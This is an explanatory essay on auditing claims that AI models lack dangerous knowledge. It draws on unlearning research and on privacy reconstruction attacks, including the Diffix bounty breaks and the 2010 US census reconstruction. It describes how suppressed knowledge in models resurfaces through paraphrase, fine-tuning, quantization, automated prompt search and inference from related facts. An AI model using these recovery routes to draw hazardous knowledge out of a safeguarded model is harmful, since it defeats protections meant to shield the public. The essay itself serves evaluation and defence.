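# What Reconstruction and Extraction Tests Can Show About Whether a Model Lacks Dangerous Knowledge

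## What it means for a model to lack knowledge

Developers of AI models sometimes claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, meaning facts or procedures that would materially help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon. They may have filtered such material out of the training text or altered the model after training. Outsiders mostly check the claim by trying to extract the knowledge from the model. Statistical agencies have faced a similar problem for decades, because they publish tables that summarise private records and need to know whether someone could use the tables to identify people. Their experience is useful for judging claims about AI models, although the two cases differ in some important ways.

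### How a model stores what it learned

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the predictions fit a huge body of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights, small by commercial standards, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Once training ends, the model runs on the weights alone.

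Much of a model's factual recall seems to happen in its feed-forward layers, which are blocks of weights that process text as numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these layers to a switchboard. When the features for "Michael" and "Jordan" are both strongly active, fixed connections in the weights retrieve whatever training has associated with that pair.

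*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) tested two models, each with about 8 billion weights, on prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". For each fact, it looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process the name for the model to still answer correctly, in this case with "German". Most facts needed more than one layer, and the layers needed were often not next to each other. Most facts could also be retrieved through at least one other set of layers.

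Whether a model can give a fact also depends on the form of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 simple facts through the training of a 7-billion-weight model and asked for each in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. In 47.9% of the fact-and-format pairs they could test, the model failed even though it could already give the fact in another format and was competent at the format in question. In one experiment on countries' official languages, switching off a small set of components inside similar models cut accuracy on a fact in one format by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in the other formats changed by at most 8%. An inspector therefore cannot determine what a model knows by reading its weights or by asking a single question.

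### Never learned, removed or suppressed

A harmless invented fact makes the different claims easier to tell apart. Suppose the bell in the clock tower of Varnholt, a fictional town, has the name Odile cast into its rim. A developer announces that a model does not know the bell's name.

The developer may mean that the model never learned it, because the training text contained nothing about the bell. Training records can support or undermine this claim about the data.

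The developer may instead have trained on documents about the bell and then removed what the model learned from them. Researchers call this unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper about how loosely the word is used, gives the strict definition. It divides the training data D into a forget set F, whose influence the developer wants gone, and a retain set R, which is everything else. Unlearning succeeds if the altered model is indistinguishable from a fresh model trained on R alone. Because training involves chance, two runs never end in quite the same weights, so the definition compares probability distributions over models. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be equal, while approximate unlearning allows a distance of up to some tolerance τ between them. The researcher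 has to choose both τ and how to measure the distance.

The model trained on R alone is a reference model, a comparable model that never saw the target data. It shows the score to expect on a test when the knowledge is absent, which is seldom zero. A model trained on text about bells in general will produce plausible names for this one and occasionally guess Odile. Yoon and colleagues therefore object to treating ever lower scores as ever better unlearning. A model that refuses every question about Varnholt scores zero, but a model that had never seen text about the place would not behave that way. Retraining a leading model from scratch is usually too expensive, so they suggest stand-ins, such as a smaller retraining study or the last version of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set, provided the researcher states what the stand-in approximates.

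The remaining possibility is suppression. The weights still hold the name, but the developer has made it hard to get out, perhaps by training the model to refuse, scrambling its internal activity on related prompts, or putting a filter between the model and the user. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), most methods called unlearning in generative AI are suppression. Someone who sees only the model's answers may be unable to tell suppression from removal. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang and Lee, 2026) tested 12 major unlearning methods on image classifiers by steering the models' intermediate layers to see whether the lost information would come back. With most of the methods, much of it did, though the result carries over to language models only by analogy.

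Which claim a developer needs to prove depends on who has access to the weights. Most commercial models sit behind an interface that lets users exchange text with the model while the company keeps the weights. Suppressing the knowledge may be enough for these models, because the company can monitor and filter the traffic and repair a hole once somebody finds it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, rates suppression as an effective defence against people who can only send prompts, but only under standard conditions, because adversarial prompts may still recover the knowledge. Suppression is a weaker defence if the company also lets customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own text.

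Anyone who downloads a model's weights can alter them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid earlier attempts to make models resist such tampering. Suppressing knowledge in an open model therefore offers little protection, and the developer has to show that the model never learned the material or that it has truly been removed. The survey describes true removal from large language models as an unsolved problem. Even true absence gives limited protection, because O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were trained on filtered text, could still use dangerous material when a prompt supplied it.

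A model can also meet the strict definition and still know a fact contained in the forget set. Suppose the forget set holds every document about the clock tower, but an old festival programme in the retain set mentions the bell called Odile. The reference model can then give the bell's name, and so can a correctly unlearned model. Yoon and colleagues accept this because their definition concerns the influence of particular documents. This is the right result for someone who wants one website's text out of the model, but it is a failure for weapons knowledge, because the harm does not depend on which document the model learned from.

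### The usual proxy for dangerous knowledge

Researchers cannot publish tests full of real weapons instructions, so they use a substitute. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. Experts wrote the questions and removed anything sensitive. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, counts 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Ordinary open models do well on the test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about 86% on the biology questions.

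Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, while a model with a high score may still be unable to put the steps together. As some support for using the public questions as a proxy, they found that two models scored about the same on them as on 122 biology questions held back as too sensitive, both before and after unlearning. But a low score can also come from suppression, and the benchmark has no defined forget set or reference model for distinguishing suppression from missing knowledge. A high score can also mislead, because the wording of the options makes some answers easy to guess, so O'Brien and colleagues kept a subset of 868 biology questions that are less open to such guessing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the chemistry questions, warns that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate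 an operational ability to make chemical weapons.

### What a successful attack shows, and what a failed one shows

Attacks on a model take two main forms. Extraction means getting the model to output specific content that it holds. For example, an auditor asks what name is on the Varnholt bell, and the model writes "Odile". Reconstruction means working out a fact by combining many outputs, none of which states it alone. The auditor might learn from one answer that Varnholt named its bell after the founder's only daughter, and from another that the founder's only daughter was called Odile.

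If a model gives the right name in answer to an open question, and reference models almost never do, the auditor has good evidence that the model has the knowledge. One such success is enough to refute a claim of absence, provided the attack did not supply the answer. The question "Is the bell called Odile?" supplies it, and a list of four options gives the model a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. If the auditor fine-tunes the model on a guidebook to Varnholt and it then produces the name, this shows only that the model can be taught. A success in any of these cases would be a false positive, a result taken as evidence of knowledge when the model guessed, inferred or had just learned the answer from the test. To rule out false positives, the auditor needs a baseline, the success rate expected from chance or general inference without access to the protected information.

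A model trained on no text about the bell might still infer its name from the town's customs and the founder's family tree. The answer would then show that a user can get the name from the model, but it would be no evidence that the developer trained on the bell documents.

If the model replies that it does not know, the auditor has learned only that this question, as worded, did not work. The model may lack the name, may have learned to refuse questions about Varnholt, or may hold the name in a form that a different kind of question would elicit. Yoon and colleagues list changes that have recovered content that had appeared forgotten in earlier tests, including paraphrase, translation into other languages, a little further training, and quantization, a routine compression of the weights. A single failed attack therefore cannot rule out a false negative, a result that reports knowledge as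 absent when it is present.

In the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would make a model give up the answer to one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps against the original model, which shows that the attack could work on a model that held the knowledge. Against the unlearned model, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. This is evidence that the unlearned model resists that kind of prompt attack on those two questions. The search did not test fine-tuning, and the paper reports that the unlearning method does not prevent relearning of hazardous information in open models.

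### Statistical disclosure control

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods statistical agencies use to publish figures without revealing individual records. An agency that releases a table of ages and households is also making a claim of absence, namely that nobody can recover the private records used to produce it. The field's record is useful because outsiders and agencies have tested such claims, most famously in a reconstruction experiment on the 2010 US census. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, describes another case, from health data. Genetic studies used to publish only how common each gene variant was among their participants. In 2008, researchers showed that anyone with a person's DNA and the same figures for the general population could use these summaries to tell whether that person had taken part. The US National Institutes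 of Health and the Wellcome Trust changed their access rules in response.

Privacy research also had to decide what counts as a successful attack. A reader can learn from published statistics that smoking causes cancer, and so learn something about the health of a neighbour who smokes. Dwork and colleagues do not count this as a breach of privacy, because the reader would have learned the same thing if the neighbour had not taken part in the study. An auditor can apply the same test to AI with a reference model, which is trained without the target material. The auditor checks how much of that material the reference model can still produce.

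It is clear what to remove when the target is a census record. The record concerns one person or household, with an obvious claim over it, and it reached the agency from one source. A dangerous fact has no owner in this sense, and it may appear in thousands of papers, textbooks and forum posts. Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found the problem hard even for songs and books. Someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song does not know which documents, quotations and near-copies in a corpus of trillions of tokens enable the model to reproduce it. Suppression was often weak when they chose the forget set by matching words or exact strings. Choosing it with the test in mind made suppression almost complete, but the model also got worse on content that nobody had asked to remove.

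A dangerous fact may also follow from harmless ones. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that after a developer removes a particular chemical synthesis, a model may rebuild it from the ordinary chemistry that remains. This makes it hard to decide what to leave out of the reference model's training data. If the developer leaves out only the documents that state the fact, the reference model may still infer it. Leaving out everything that implies the fact could mean leaving out most of chemistry. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with Spiderman. Removing the copyrighted pictures leaves pictures of people in Halloween costumes, and removing comic books, spiders, red and blue takes away far more than anyone intended. A developer who claims that knowledge is absent therefore has to say what belongs in the forget set, and an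 auditor may reasonably dispute that choice before running any test.

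## What the mathematics of reconstruction proves

Published totals can reveal private figures even when every total covers more than one business. In *An American privacy emergency* (2026), a post opposing a new US ban on adding random noise to official statistics, Cynthia Dwork and six other privacy researchers imagine a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend. Each town has one brewery and one bottling company. The law forbids the statistics office from revealing how many people any one business employs, so it publishes only totals that combine two businesses.

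Let a be the number of staff at the North Bend brewery and b the number at the North Bend bottling company. Let c and d be the same figures for South Bend. With staff numbers filled in for illustration, the office publishes these totals:

- beer-related businesses in North Bend: a + b = 17
- beer-related businesses in South Bend: c + d = 29
- breweries in the county: a + c = 32
- publicly owned companies, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler: a + d = 21

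Adding the last two lines gives 2a + c + d = 53. Since c + d = 29, 2a must be 24, so the North Bend brewery employs 12 people. The other lines then give b = 5, c = 20 and d = 9. A reader with no inside knowledge can therefore work out exactly how many people each of the four companies employs.

In the researchers' example, the office also publishes the county's total for bottling, here b + d = 14. This total adds no information because it follows from the first three. The ownership total is what lets a reader work out the individual values. Without it, a reader could raise a and d by one, lower b and c by one, and still match every published figure. An official who checked each total separately would have found nothing wrong.

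Small random changes to each total would stop the equations from giving exact answers. But they would also make the statistics less useful, so an agency needs to know how much noise is enough.

### When the attacker can ask everything

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out the first general answer in 2003. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the argument.

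A database holds one secret bit for each of n people, which is 1 if the person has some medical condition and 0 if not. The attacker knows who is in the database but none of the bits. In a subset-sum query, the attacker names a group of people and asks for the sum of their bits, which is the number of people in the group with the condition. The database adds noise to the true sum, but the published answer is never off by more than αn, where α is a small fraction.

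Dinur and Nissim proved that if the attacker asks about every possible group, and every answer is within αn of the truth, the attacker can recover the secret bits of all but at most 4αn people.

The attacker collects an answer for each of the 2^n possible groups, counting the empty one, then looks for any list of n bits that fits all the answers to within αn. At least one such list exists, because the true list fits. The attacker may find a different one, so the proof has to show that every list that fits is close to the true one.

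For any list that fits, let S be the group of people whose true bit is 1 but whose guessed bit is 0. The true count of 1s in S is therefore the size of S, and the guessed count is zero. The attacker asked about every group, so one of the answers is about S, though the attacker doesn't know which. That answer is within αn of the true count, and it is also within αn of zero because the guess fits. The two counts therefore differ by at most 2αn, so S contains at most 2αn people.

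By the same reasoning, the group of people whose true bit is 0 but whose guessed bit is 1 also has at most 2αn members, because its true count is zero and its guessed count is the size of the group. Together, the two groups contain every mistake in the guess, so the guess has at most 4αn mistakes.

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, each answer may be off by up to 10. Suppose a guess wrongly assigns 0 to 25 people. The published answer for those 25 would be between 15 and 35. Their count under the guess is zero, which is more than 10 away, so the attacker would reject the guess. An accepted guess can therefore contain at most 20 mistakes of each kind, so the attacker gets at least 960 of the 1,000 people right.

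This result holds whatever the secret bits are. Dwork and colleagues point out in their survey of privacy attacks that the attack cannot be relying on a general pattern, such as a link between smoking and cancer, because it works just as well on bits with no pattern. The information must therefore have come from the records, so a success of this kind is not a false positive caused by good guessing.

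### A practical attack

Asking about every group is impossible in practice, because even with 1,000 people the number of possible groups has 302 digits. Dinur and Nissim therefore gave another attack that uses far fewer queries but needs more accurate answers.

The attacker now asks about randomly chosen groups, tossing a coin for each person to decide whether to include them. A number of queries proportional to n is enough. Searching through all lists of zeros and ones would still take too long, so the attacker lets each bit be a fraction between 0 and 1. This turns the search into a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. The attacker finds a list of fractions that fits the answers and rounds each one to the nearer of 0 and 1.

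How accurate the answers must be for the attack to work depends on how the mistakes in a guess cancel out. Suppose a guess wrongly counts 200 people and wrongly omits another 200. A random group will contain about half of these 400 people, and most of the mistakes within it will cancel, just as heads and tails do in a long run of coin tosses. The remaining error in the group's count is typically around half the square root of 400, or 10. An attacker can detect that error and reject the guess if the answers are accurate to within 2, but not if they may be off by 50.

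In general, a guess survives only if its number of mistakes is at most some constant times the square of the error in the answers. For the attack to recover nearly everyone, that square must be much smaller than n, so the error must be well below the square root of n.

Dwork and Yekhanin, in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (2008), later improved the attack by replacing the random groups with n carefully chosen ones and the linear program with a much faster calculation. For a version with 2n queries, Dwork and colleagues prove that the share of people the attacker gets wrong is at most 16α²n. For 1,000 people and answers accurate to within 2, α is 0.002 and the attacker misjudges at most 64 people. If the answers may be off by 10, the bound is 1,600 mistakes, which is more than the number of people, so it guarantees nothing. The exhaustive attack, with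 the same error of 10, got at most 40 people wrong. How much a given amount of noise protects people therefore depends on how many questions the attacker can ask.

Occasional answers with large errors do not protect a database from reconstruction. According to Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, an attacker can reconstruct the data efficiently if at least 75% of the answers have small errors, and a slower attack needs only 51%. Dwork and Yekhanin show why reconstruction can fail when exactly half the answers have small errors. The database could answer half the queries from the true bits and the other half from their exact opposites, and the attacker could not tell which set was real.

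These theorems do not transfer directly to language models because they assume that most answers are close to a true count, whereas a chatbot may be wrong by any amount or refuse to reply. They therefore cannot be used to calculate how many questions it would take to bring out a fact about bells or pathogens. But as with the breweries, an inspector cannot establish that a model is safe by checking its outputs one at a time.

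### Why surviving reconstruction is not enough

Suppose the owner of the 1,000 records picks 500 of them at random, discards the rest, and answers every query from those 500, doubling each count to make up for the missing half. Most of the answers will be fairly accurate. If the true count is 400, for example, the doubled count is typically off by about 15.

An attacker cannot reconstruct this database because the answers contain no information about the 500 discarded people, whose bits the attacker can only guess. If the bits are as unpredictable as coin tosses, an attacker who recovers the other 500 perfectly would still average only about 750 correct bits out of 1,000. This does not contradict the first theorem, which requires a good answer to every query. A query about the 500 discarded people would return zero, when the true count might be 250.

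But the method may protect nobody in the half that the owner kept, and the attacker could recover all 500 of those people's secrets. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues write that preventing reconstruction attacks "does not mean preserving privacy". Dwork and colleagues often hear people defend weak privacy protections by saying that only a few individuals will be hurt. They reply that sampling already offers a clear solution where that risk is acceptable.

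The same gap matters for dangerous knowledge. An auditor might try to extract a forget set of 1,000 items and recover only a small part of it. If a model fails the test only when nearly the whole set can be extracted, this model passes. It could still hold a hundred of the items word for word, and someone planning an attack may need only one. Resistance to reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is absent, and an auditor has to check which items were extracted as well as how many.

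Some attacks succeed even where reconstruction is impossible. An attacker may be able to tell whether a particular person is in a dataset, as with the published DNA statistics, from answers with errors well above the square root of n.

### Diffix, a system that promised to do better

The startup Aircloak tried to avoid the trade-off with a product called Diffix, which sat between an analyst and a private database and answered an unlimited number of statistical queries with little noise. Aircloak advertised it as compliant with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Cohen and Nissim (2018) report in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* that the company also said the French data protection authority had assessed Diffix and found that it provided the level of anonymity the law requires.

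Aircloak had designed Diffix with the known attacks in mind. Repeating a query did not help an attacker, because the system reused the same noise. Diffix also withheld very small counts and refused many kinds of query. Its main defense was to add a fresh layer of noise for every condition in a query. An attacker who wanted a random group of 500 people would normally have to list them one by one, which takes 500 conditions. Independent layers of noise partly cancel, so 500 layers of size 1 add up to noise of about 22, the square root of 500, which is the scale at which the efficient attack stops working.

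Aircloak then ran a bounty programme from December 2017 to May 2018, offering researchers prizes of $100 to $5,000 for breaking the system. *Procedures and Rules for Phase 1 of the Diffix Bounty Program* (Francis, 2018) explains that attackers earned credit only for doing better than a statistical guess, which is the kind of baseline an auditor needs. If 90% of the people in a database share a postcode, anyone can be right 90% of the time by naming that postcode. An attack that is right 95% of the time closes half of the remaining gap to 100%, so it scores 50%.

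Cohen and Nissim got around the layers of noise by writing a single arithmetic condition on each client's identification number instead of listing people. The condition was true for some numbers and false for others in a pattern close enough to random. By changing the constants in the formula, they could produce thousands of different groups with only a few conditions each time, and the noise in the answers stayed at about 4.

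Their target was a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They wanted to know which loans had a particular status, and assumed they already had the clients' numbers. They began with a range of 73 loans, put 3,500 queries to Diffix and solved the linear program, which gave the correct answer for all 73. They repeated this on ranges of 110, 130 and 142 loans, and the attack recovered all 455 secrets across the four ranges. Aircloak confirmed that the attack had earned the best possible score. For these ranges the square root of n lies between about 8.5 and 12, so noise of 4 was below the level the theory requires.

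The attack required knowing the client numbers beforehand, which was a weakness, so Cohen and Nissim simulated Diffix's noise and tried to work out which numbers were in the database. Among 100 possible numbers, they identified 11 of the 12 that were present and included none that were absent. In other simulations, with 100 records and the same noise, accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 queries and 99% at 2,050, so they probably needed fewer than the 3,500 queries they used.

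Aircloak responded by forbidding mathematical functions on columns in which most values belong to a single person. That blocked the attack, but *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes another that succeeded in a second bounty programme in the summer of 2020. Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman attacked a database of New York taxi rides. They used the latitude at which each ride began, a column that Diffix did not treat as identifying because many of its values repeat. Within a small enough group of rides, the last decimal places differed from ride to ride and served as a source of randomness. The team recovered whether each passenger had paid in cash or by card with more than 95% accuracy. By attacking one digit at a time, they also recovered about 90% of the values in a column of social security numbers. Aircloak then banned arithmetic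 inside the rounding functions that both attacks had relied on.

*When the signal is in the noise*, by the Computational Privacy Group at Imperial College London, describes a different attack on Diffix. Part of Diffix's noise depended on exactly which people a query selected, so the group could infer one person's private attribute by comparing the noise in related answers. *QuerySnout* (2022) later automated the search for attacks. The program tried combinations of queries against Diffix and other systems and found attacks that matched, and often beat, those designed by hand.

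Francis wrote in the Diffix bounty rules that the lack of a demonstrated attack does not mean that no attack exists. He argued that paying people to look for weaknesses was a reasonable if imperfect alternative to a proof, because 15 years of research had not produced a provable method that was usable in general, and complex systems resist mathematical proof. In *Diffix Elm*, Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues describe a later version that removed all but the most essential query features. They judged its safety by running every attack known to them, and they accept that it gives weaker anonymity than strict differential privacy. They also observe that reports of malicious people re-identifying anonymised data are rare.

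That may fairly describe the everyday risk, but it is a poor basis for claiming that information is absent. Before the first bounty programme, Cohen and Nissim knew of no successful reconstruction attack on any commercial system of this kind. An auditor who relied on known attacks would have passed Diffix, even though the 2003 theorems already gave a reason to fail it, because it offered unlimited and fairly accurate answers. An AI developer who blocks each published jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) is in much the same position as Aircloak was after each round of fixes.

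### Why a proof covers attacks nobody has invented

Differential privacy came out of this work in 2006. It is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a set factor. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results R,

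Pr[M(x) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ R].

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so a result with a 10% chance without somebody's record has at most an 11.05% chance with it. A common looser version adds a tiny probability δ to this limit, to allow for rare events in which the factor does not hold.

Noise can provide this guarantee for a simple count. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1. If the noise follows a distribution whose probability falls by a factor of e^ε with each step away from zero, then changing the count by 1 changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε. Each further query weakens the guarantee. Ten queries at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of up to 1, so agencies that use the method set a fixed limit on the total ε, called a privacy budget.

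An attack is a calculation on the published result, and it succeeds for some set of possible results. The definition applies to every set of results, so the attack's chance of success is at most e^ε times what it would have been without the person's record. This bound holds for any attack, regardless of the attacker's computing power.

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, turn this into a limit on an attacker's success. They use a version of the definition in which one record replaces another. If the attacker could have guessed a secret with probability p before seeing any output, then afterwards the probability of success is at most

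e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

For a secret that the attacker had a 1% chance of guessing, the limit is about 2.7% with ε = 1 and above 99% with ε = 10. The value of a proof therefore depends on ε.

A proof sets an upper bound on how much a system leaks, and an attack sets a lower bound. If an attack recovers 60 secrets out of 100, and guessing would recover 10, the system leaks at least enough to account for the difference. If the attack recovers only 10, the leak might still be large, because a different attack could do better. Auditors can use attacks in statistical tests that catch a false claim about ε, but a test that finds no violation does not prove the claim. Swanberg and colleagues say that many organisations use values of ε so large that the formal guarantee means almost nothing, then point to failed attacks as evidence that the data is safe. They warn that better attacks could overturn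 that evidence.

### What a certificate of unlearning covers

Researchers have tried to apply the same kind of proof to unlearning. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) defines certified unlearning by comparing an unlearning method with retraining without the deleted records. For every set of possible models, the probabilities that the two procedures produce a model in that set must be within a factor of e^ε of each other, give or take a small δ. Developers usually meet this condition by adding noise to the weights or to the training process.

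The guarantee differs slightly from that of differential privacy. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) explains that differential privacy gives a guarantee in advance, for every possible dataset and record, while unlearning is done in response to a particular request about a model that already exists. The two overlap because any single record has little influence on a model trained with differential privacy, so the developer can delete a record and leave the model as it is. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) uses this link to derive certificates from privacy guarantees.

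A certificate of this sort is strong evidence for one person's record, but a dangerous fact may appear in hundreds of documents, and the guarantee weakens with each one. Removing one document from the full dataset changes the probability of any given outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Each further removal can change it by up to the same factor again, so removing k documents can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε).

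The bell of Varnholt, the fictional town from earlier, shows how fast this happens. Suppose a reference model trained on no text about the bell guesses its name correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and a developer offers a guarantee with ε = 0.1 for each document. The table shows how often a certified model could give the name, Odile, depending on how many documents mentioned it.

| Documents naming the bell | Factor e^(kε) | Highest rate of correct answers the guarantee allows |
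|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 148 | 15% |
| 70 | 1,097 | no useful limit |
| 200 | about 485 million | no useful limit |

With 200 documents the factor is e^20, so the certificate would hold even if the model gave the right name almost every time. An auditor needs other evidence to determine whether the model knows the name.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a real model of this kind, with a billion weights. Researchers at Google trained it from the start with differential privacy, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised text, although every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some.

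The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records, so for a fact that appears in only ten sequences, the factor is already e^20. The model did learn some widely known facts. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and 6% for GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from years earlier. Differential privacy is meant to limit what a model learns from any one document while letting it learn what many documents have in common. It is therefore not designed to prevent a model from learning a dangerous procedure that has spread across the internet.

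A developer could instead certify the removal of all 200 documents as a group and keep ε at 0.1, but this would require more noise, which damages everything else the model has learned. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) shows that the limit on how far a deletion can shift the training signal grows in proportion to the number of deleted records. The noise has to cover that shift, so deleting 200 records may take about 200 times as much noise as deleting one. The 2025 paper on decentralised unlearning defines a method's deletion capacity as the largest number of records it can delete while keeping the model accurate enough. In that analysis, the capacity shrinks as the number of weights grows, which is a problem for models with billions of weights.

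The proofs are also hard to apply to large models. Many of the theorems assume that training has a single best solution and that deleting a record moves that solution only a limited distance. Training a large language model does not meet this condition. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that no existing method gives a practical guarantee at that scale.

Even a perfect certificate would cover only the records on the developer's list. A fact can still survive in other documents, as the name of the Varnholt bell did in the old festival programme. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, adds that a fact or capability may come from records that nobody has identified.

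The list of records also doesn't show what a model can work out. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tested whether models could recover a deleted fact from related facts. If the unlearning method left those supporting facts in place, the models could reliably infer the missing one in several steps, just as a reader of the county's totals could calculate the staff of a brewery that the office had never listed. Removing the supporting facts stopped this, but removing them without careful selection badly damaged the models' other abilities.

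## The 2010 census reconstruction experiment and the dispute over chance

The 2003 theorems showed that a database can be reconstructed from accurate answers to enough questions about it, but they did not show that anyone could do this to a national census. Researchers at the US Census Bureau tried it on the Bureau's 2010 tables. Critics replied that the attack did little better than guessing, and the two sides argued about it for years. An auditor who gets correct answers from a model that supposedly lacks dangerous knowledge faces the same objection, that guessing might have done nearly as well.

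### Why agencies trusted tables

Statistical agencies publish two main kinds of data. Tables give counts, such as the number of men aged 25 to 29 in a neighbourhood. Microdata are individual records without names. For about half a century, agencies set looser rules for tables because they assumed tables were safer, since counts hide individuals.

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Census Bureau applied stricter rules to microdata than to tables in 2010. The Bureau released microdata for only 10% of the population, blurred some details, and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 residents. Yet it published tables for individual census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps. About 6.2 million blocks were inhabited, some by a single person. In all, the Bureau published more than 150 billion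 statistics.

The tables did have one protection, called swapping. Before counting, the Bureau exchanged some households between areas. It kept the details secret, but Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census*, pieced together a likely version from official papers, court documents and interviews with staff. In that version, the Bureau looked for households that stood out, for example by race, and exchanged each with a household elsewhere in the state that had the same number of people and the same number of adults. They cite one estimate that the Bureau swapped 2% to 4% of households. The published tables were exact counts of this slightly altered file.

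Abowd and colleagues wanted to know whether an outsider could reconstruct the file from the tables. If so, the Bureau had in effect released microdata that its own rules did not allow it to release.

### How the attack worked

The easiest case is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. A table of race shows one White person, a table of White residents by sex and age shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third table shows that nobody on the block is Hispanic. No single table contains the resident's race, ethnicity, sex and age range, but combining the three gives all four.

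Reconstructing larger blocks requires a computer. The unknowns are the numbers of residents of each possible type, where a type is a combination of sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not). Each published count is the sum of some of these unknowns, just as each total in the brewery example was the sum of two staff numbers. The unknowns must be whole numbers because they count people. This makes the problem an integer program, a search for whole numbers that satisfy a set of equations.

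The team used 34 of the 180 published table sets, which supplied about 5 billion independent statistics. Commercial software solved the equations area by area, and the team kept the first solution it found. This produced 308.7 million records without names, one for each person in the census.

To add names, the team needed a second file listing people's names, addresses, sexes and dates of birth. They converted each address to a block and looked for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age, using each record only once. When they found one, they attached its race and ethnicity to the name. They did this with two different files:

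- A commercial file combined data that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. It was not very good. Only 37% of its entries agreed with the census on the person, the block, the sex and the age band.
- A high-quality file came from the census responses themselves, without race and ethnicity. It imitated an attacker who knows almost perfectly who lives where.

Finally, the team checked the attacker's claims against the confidential responses from before any swapping. They call the share of claims that were correct the attack's precision. An outsider could not make this check, but could get a rough estimate from a small survey.

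### Proving a reconstruction correct from public data

A reconstruction may fit every published table and still be wrong, because a different set of people might produce the same counts. The team therefore calculated "solution variability", an upper limit on the share of records that can differ between any two reconstructions that fit the tables.

Suppose the tables show that a block has two residents, both men, one aged 30 to 34 and the other aged 40 to 44. They also show that one is Black and one is White, but not which is which. Two reconstructions fit, and they disagree about both men, so solution variability is 100%. If the Bureau then publishes a table of Black residents by age, only one reconstruction fits and solution variability falls to zero.

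Anyone can do this calculation from the public tables. If the result is zero, an attacker can prove that the reconstruction matches the file behind the tables without seeing that file. Abowd and colleagues found zero variability in 70% of inhabited blocks. These blocks average about 22 residents, so together they hold 97 million people, a little under a third of the population. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the file.

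The proof is limited to age bands, because most of the block tables group people by age. Combining the tables gives single years up to 21 and then 16 wider bands, most of them five years long. The proof is also limited to the swapped file, in which some records on a block describe a household that really lives elsewhere.

An earlier version of the experiment used 32 table sets instead of 34. It found zero variability in 65% of blocks, which held 82.9 million people. The two extra tables, both on race, added 14.3 million people. They had been just as exposed before, because the Bureau had published the two tables years earlier, but the weaker attack had not revealed this. The 34-table version probably understates the exposure too. It left out every table about households and did not try to work out which reconstruction was most likely when several fitted the tables.

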